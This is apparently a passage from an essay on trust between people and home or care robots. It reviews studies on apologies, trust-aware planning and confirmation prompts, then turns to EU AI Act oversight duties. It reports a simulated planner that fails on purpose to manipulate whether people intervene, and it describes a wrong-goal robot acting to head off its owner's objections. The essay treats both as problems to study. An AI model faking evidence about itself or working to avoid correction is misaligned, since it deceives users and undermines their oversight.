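Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "this time" is more convincing than one about "next time", which may never come. They recommend that a robot wait to address an error until the person next has to decide whether to trust it. This is good advice for a robot that has fixed the problem. A home robot that hasn't could say "Sorry about yesterday, I'll do better tonight" and then make the same mistake with someone's tablets.

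In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) had people deliver medicines in a simulated hospital over 60 rounds while also doing a counting task. In each round, they could send a robot by itself or steer it by remote control. A successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and a manual delivery always earned 30.

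The robots succeeded 75% of the time, so sending one alone earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points. Steering was worth more than twice as much. A robot would have needed a success rate of about 87% to justify sending it alone.

After each failure, the robot gave one of four kinds of message. The researchers then fitted a model in which a person's trust is either high or low, using data from 16 people. The table shows how likely trust was to stay high or recover:

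| Message after a failed delivery | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, such as blaming the room information | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation, including a fix | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

People in the high-trust state sent the robot alone at least 91% of the time, and those in the low-trust state did so about half the time. By the scoring rules, even the second group relied on it too much. The messages that best protected trust therefore kept people in the state that earned them fewer points. (Some may have accepted a lower score to avoid the work of steering.)

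The long explanations sounded like good evidence, but at least one gave no reason to trust the next robot. In it, the robot said that a smudge on its cameras had caused the error and that a staff member had cleaned the lens. This didn't make the next robot more trustworthy, because each round used a differently named robot and the success rate stayed at 75%. Every failure also came with a message, so the study can't show how trust would have changed if the robot had said nothing.

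Mangalindan and colleagues advise against untrue denials. A robot with the wrong goal raises a harder problem, because it could deny an error in good faith. In an experiment described in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots who goof*, a robot picked up wrong boxes and sometimes claimed it had picked the correct one. The man's robot could make the same claim about his tablets in good faith.

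*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) examined which parts of trust an apology restores. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks in one task and counted them in another. In each task, the robot first succeeded and showed a happy face. Then it failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

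In the fetching task, average trust on a 100-point scale was 76.5 after the success, 57.0 after the failure and 65.6 after the apology, so 44% of the lost trust returned after the apology. In the counting task, 38% returned. Ratings of the robot's warmth recovered most, while ratings of its competence recovered only partly. People seem to have distinguished a pleasant robot from a capable one to some extent, but they still rated it as more competent after the apology without any new evidence that it was.

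After one failure, 90% of participants would have given the robot another similar task, and after two, 63% would have. That drop is a sensible response to the robot's record. However, every participant heard the apologies, so Naderi and colleagues can't separate the effect of the apologies from that of the passing of time.

### Plainer robots

If warmth helps a robot recover trust it hasn't earned, designers could make robots less warm. The health-care study provides a small test of this. Its less sociable robot didn't greet the user, recall earlier conversations, show empathy or gesture. Of the people who saw it, 58% would have taken the medicine when it told them to, compared with 70% for the sociable version. Again, this difference could be due to chance.

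People were also less likely to follow plainer robots in the virtual emergencies at UC Merced, although the wider evidence on humanlike form is mixed. Neither study tested whether people also ignored a plain robot more often when it was right, which would matter a great deal in a real fire. A plain design is easiest to justify for tasks where charm has no use, such as clearing a table.

### Planning around the user's trust

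A robot could also estimate how much its user trusts it and plan accordingly. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built such a system for clearing a table. Their trust-POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard method of planning when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7.

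The table held three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reached for something, the person could let it continue or take over. The team scored points as follows:

| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| The person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues used data from 222 people to model how trust changes and how it affects intervention. Successes tended to raise trust and failures to lower it, with bigger falls when trust was high. In the model, trust determines *b*, the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with an object. For the glass, the probability that they let it continue is then

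P(lets it continue) = 1 / (1 + e^−(3*b* − 9(1 − *b*)))

Someone who thinks the robot has a 50% chance of succeeding with the glass lets it continue about 5% of the time. Someone who puts the chance at 75% lets it continue half the time, and at 90%, about 86% of the time.

The robot can't observe the person's trust directly, so it keeps a probability for each trust level and updates these based on what the person does and how each attempt turns out. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected total score, accounting for how each action will affect trust and therefore later interventions. In this task, it moved the bottles first and left the glass until trust had grown. A comparison robot that ignored trust reached for the glass first.

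Chen and colleagues tested both robots with 201 people online and 20 in a laboratory. With the trust-POMDP, online participants intervened 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. Laboratory participants never intervened for the can and did so 71% less often for the glass. Teams with the trust-POMDP also scored significantly more points in both settings.

The robot never failed in these tests, so every intervention was unnecessary. The results show that the planner can correct undertrust, but not whether it can correct overtrust, because there were no real errors for people to miss.

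For that case, the researchers ran simulations in which the robot would drop the glass 90% of the time, and they allowed the planner to fail on purpose. The robot reached for the can first to see whether the simulated person would step in. If the person didn't, the robot took this as a sign of high trust and deliberately failed with the bottles. By the time it reached for the glass, the person was likely to take over. This policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that tried to maximise trust.

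Failing on purpose is arguably manipulation, because the robot fakes evidence about its abilities to change what the person does, and leaves them with a false belief about how well it handles bottles. In its defence, the deception saves the person's glass, and the arm in the study couldn't speak. But a robot with a voice or a screen could tell the person that it usually drops glasses. The simulated robot also had to try every object, so it couldn't leave the glass for the person. Deliberate failure beat a policy of maximising trust, but the study didn't compare it with honesty.

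Faked failures would also undermine the planner. Chen and colleagues assume that people don't expect the robot to deceive them. Once users learnt that the robot sometimes fails on purpose, they could infer much less about its abilities from a dropped bottle.

A wrong goal makes the problem worse, because the planner chooses whatever actions score highest. Suppose the man's robot had such a planner and scored points for putting the tablets away. His objections would then be obstacles, and the best plan might be to clear the plates faultlessly first, without faking anything, so that he would be less likely to interfere when it reached for the boxes. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) also treats trust as hidden and models when a person will take over, so it raises the same question of whose goal those predictions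 are used to achieve.

### Practice with failures

Staged failures are much easier to justify if the user has agreed to them. For example, a robot could show its new owner what an error looks like on the day it arrives and let them practise stopping it.

Early failures may reduce trust. In the delivery study's model, participants had a 94% chance of starting the main experiment with low trust, and Mangalindan and colleagues think failures in the five practice rounds may have contributed. But people with low trust still sent the robot alone about half the time. General suspicion could also lead people to reject a robot's good work. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that simple practice doesn't cure complacency, so the effect of a single lesson probably won't last.

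The kind of failure people practise with also matters. If the robot only ever drops glasses in practice, people may keep watching for that and miss a misread request. A better lesson would have the robot misread a request in a harmless way, such as by putting a newspaper in the cupboard along with the plates.

Repeating such tests at random, with the user's consent, could also help the robot estimate how closely the user is watching, which it can't do from silence alone. The robot makes these errors on purpose, so it can count how many the user stops. If the man stops two of ten, the robot should assume a catch rate nearer 20% than 90%. That estimate could still be off, because he might watch less carefully when the robot handles newspapers than when it handles tablets, or watch everything more carefully because he expects a test. No experiment seems to have tried this with home robots.

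### Asking before acting

With goal confirmation, the robot states its guess about what the user wants and asks before taking a step that would be hard to undo. This is the most direct protection against a wrong goal, because the user learns the robot's guess while there is still time to correct it. The analysis of the off-switch game shows when asking is worthwhile. No study appears to have measured how many wrong goals people at home would catch this way. Naderi and colleagues recommend that robots ask for confirmation after repeated errors, but they didn't test the idea.

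How much the robot learns by asking depends on how it words the question. If it asks "Shall I finish clearing the table?", the man will say yes whether or not he wants the tablets moved. It could find out by asking "Shall I put your three boxes of tablets in the high cupboard?"

Every question interrupts the user, and frequent questions may lead the user to say yes out of habit. Suppose, as an invented example, that a robot makes 20 moves in an evening and one of them serves a wrong goal. If it asks about all 20, the user may listen properly to only one question in five, and so catch the error 20% of the time. If it asks about only three, the user may listen to four in five, and so catch the error 80% of the time, but only when it is among those three. Asking about three moves is therefore better only if they include the wrong one more than 25% of the time. Three moves chosen at random would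 include it just 15% of the time.

The robot must therefore choose well what to ask about. Asking before doing "anything irreversible" is a poor rule if the robot considers only whether it can reverse the movement, because it could then put the tablets in the cupboard without asking. Under a better rule, the robot would consider what the object is for and whether its owner can reach the place where the robot plans to put it.

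Some designs might make users less likely to approve a robot's actions out of habit. The robot could ask "Where do you want these boxes?", since an absent-minded "yes" doesn't answer that question and would show that the user wasn't listening. It could also treat silence as a no, though it would then leave a table half cleared if the user fell asleep while it was working.

### Limits on what a robot may do unasked

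Another option is to rely less on the man's attention. His robot could have standing permission to move dishes but need a specific instruction to touch medicines. Or it could move anything, as long as it leaves unfamiliar objects on a tray beside him. With the tray, the robot might still misread his request, but he could see and reach the tablets.

Unlike an explanation or a practice session, these limits work even if he never looks up from his newspaper. The drawback is that on evenings when the robot has guessed correctly, he still has to give an extra instruction or put the boxes away himself. That seems a minor inconvenience for tablets, but a long list of forbidden objects could make the robot useless to an owner who can't lift a saucepan.

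Limits also depend on the robot recognising what it is holding. If it mistakes a box of tablets for an empty packet, a rule about medicines won't help. A list of things the robot may move is safer than a list of things it may not, because an object it can't identify stays where it is.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, and stop it with a button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware that they may tend to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias.

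Knowing that a robot can make mistakes is probably a weak defence against overtrust on its own. The robot in Holbrook's drone game warned people that it could be wrong, and most still gave in when it disagreed with them. A stop button is more useful, but only if the person notices that the robot is making a mistake.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

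Most robots that the AI Act covers would probably fall into the product group, but it isn't clear how much of Article 14 will apply to them. *Digital Omnibus On AI* (De Smedt, 2026) describes a mechanism in the provisional agreement for limiting the Act's requirements where product laws, such as those on machinery, already contain equivalent rules.

If a robot counts as high-risk under the AI Act, a care home that uses it will have to make sure that the staff who oversee it are competent. *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Mondaq, 2026) confirms that this duty is still in the law. Someone who uses a robot privately at home has no such duty, because the Act doesn't treat private users as deployers. They may also not benefit from the new design rules for some time, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will be covered only if their design changes significantly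 afterwards, according to The Legal 500.
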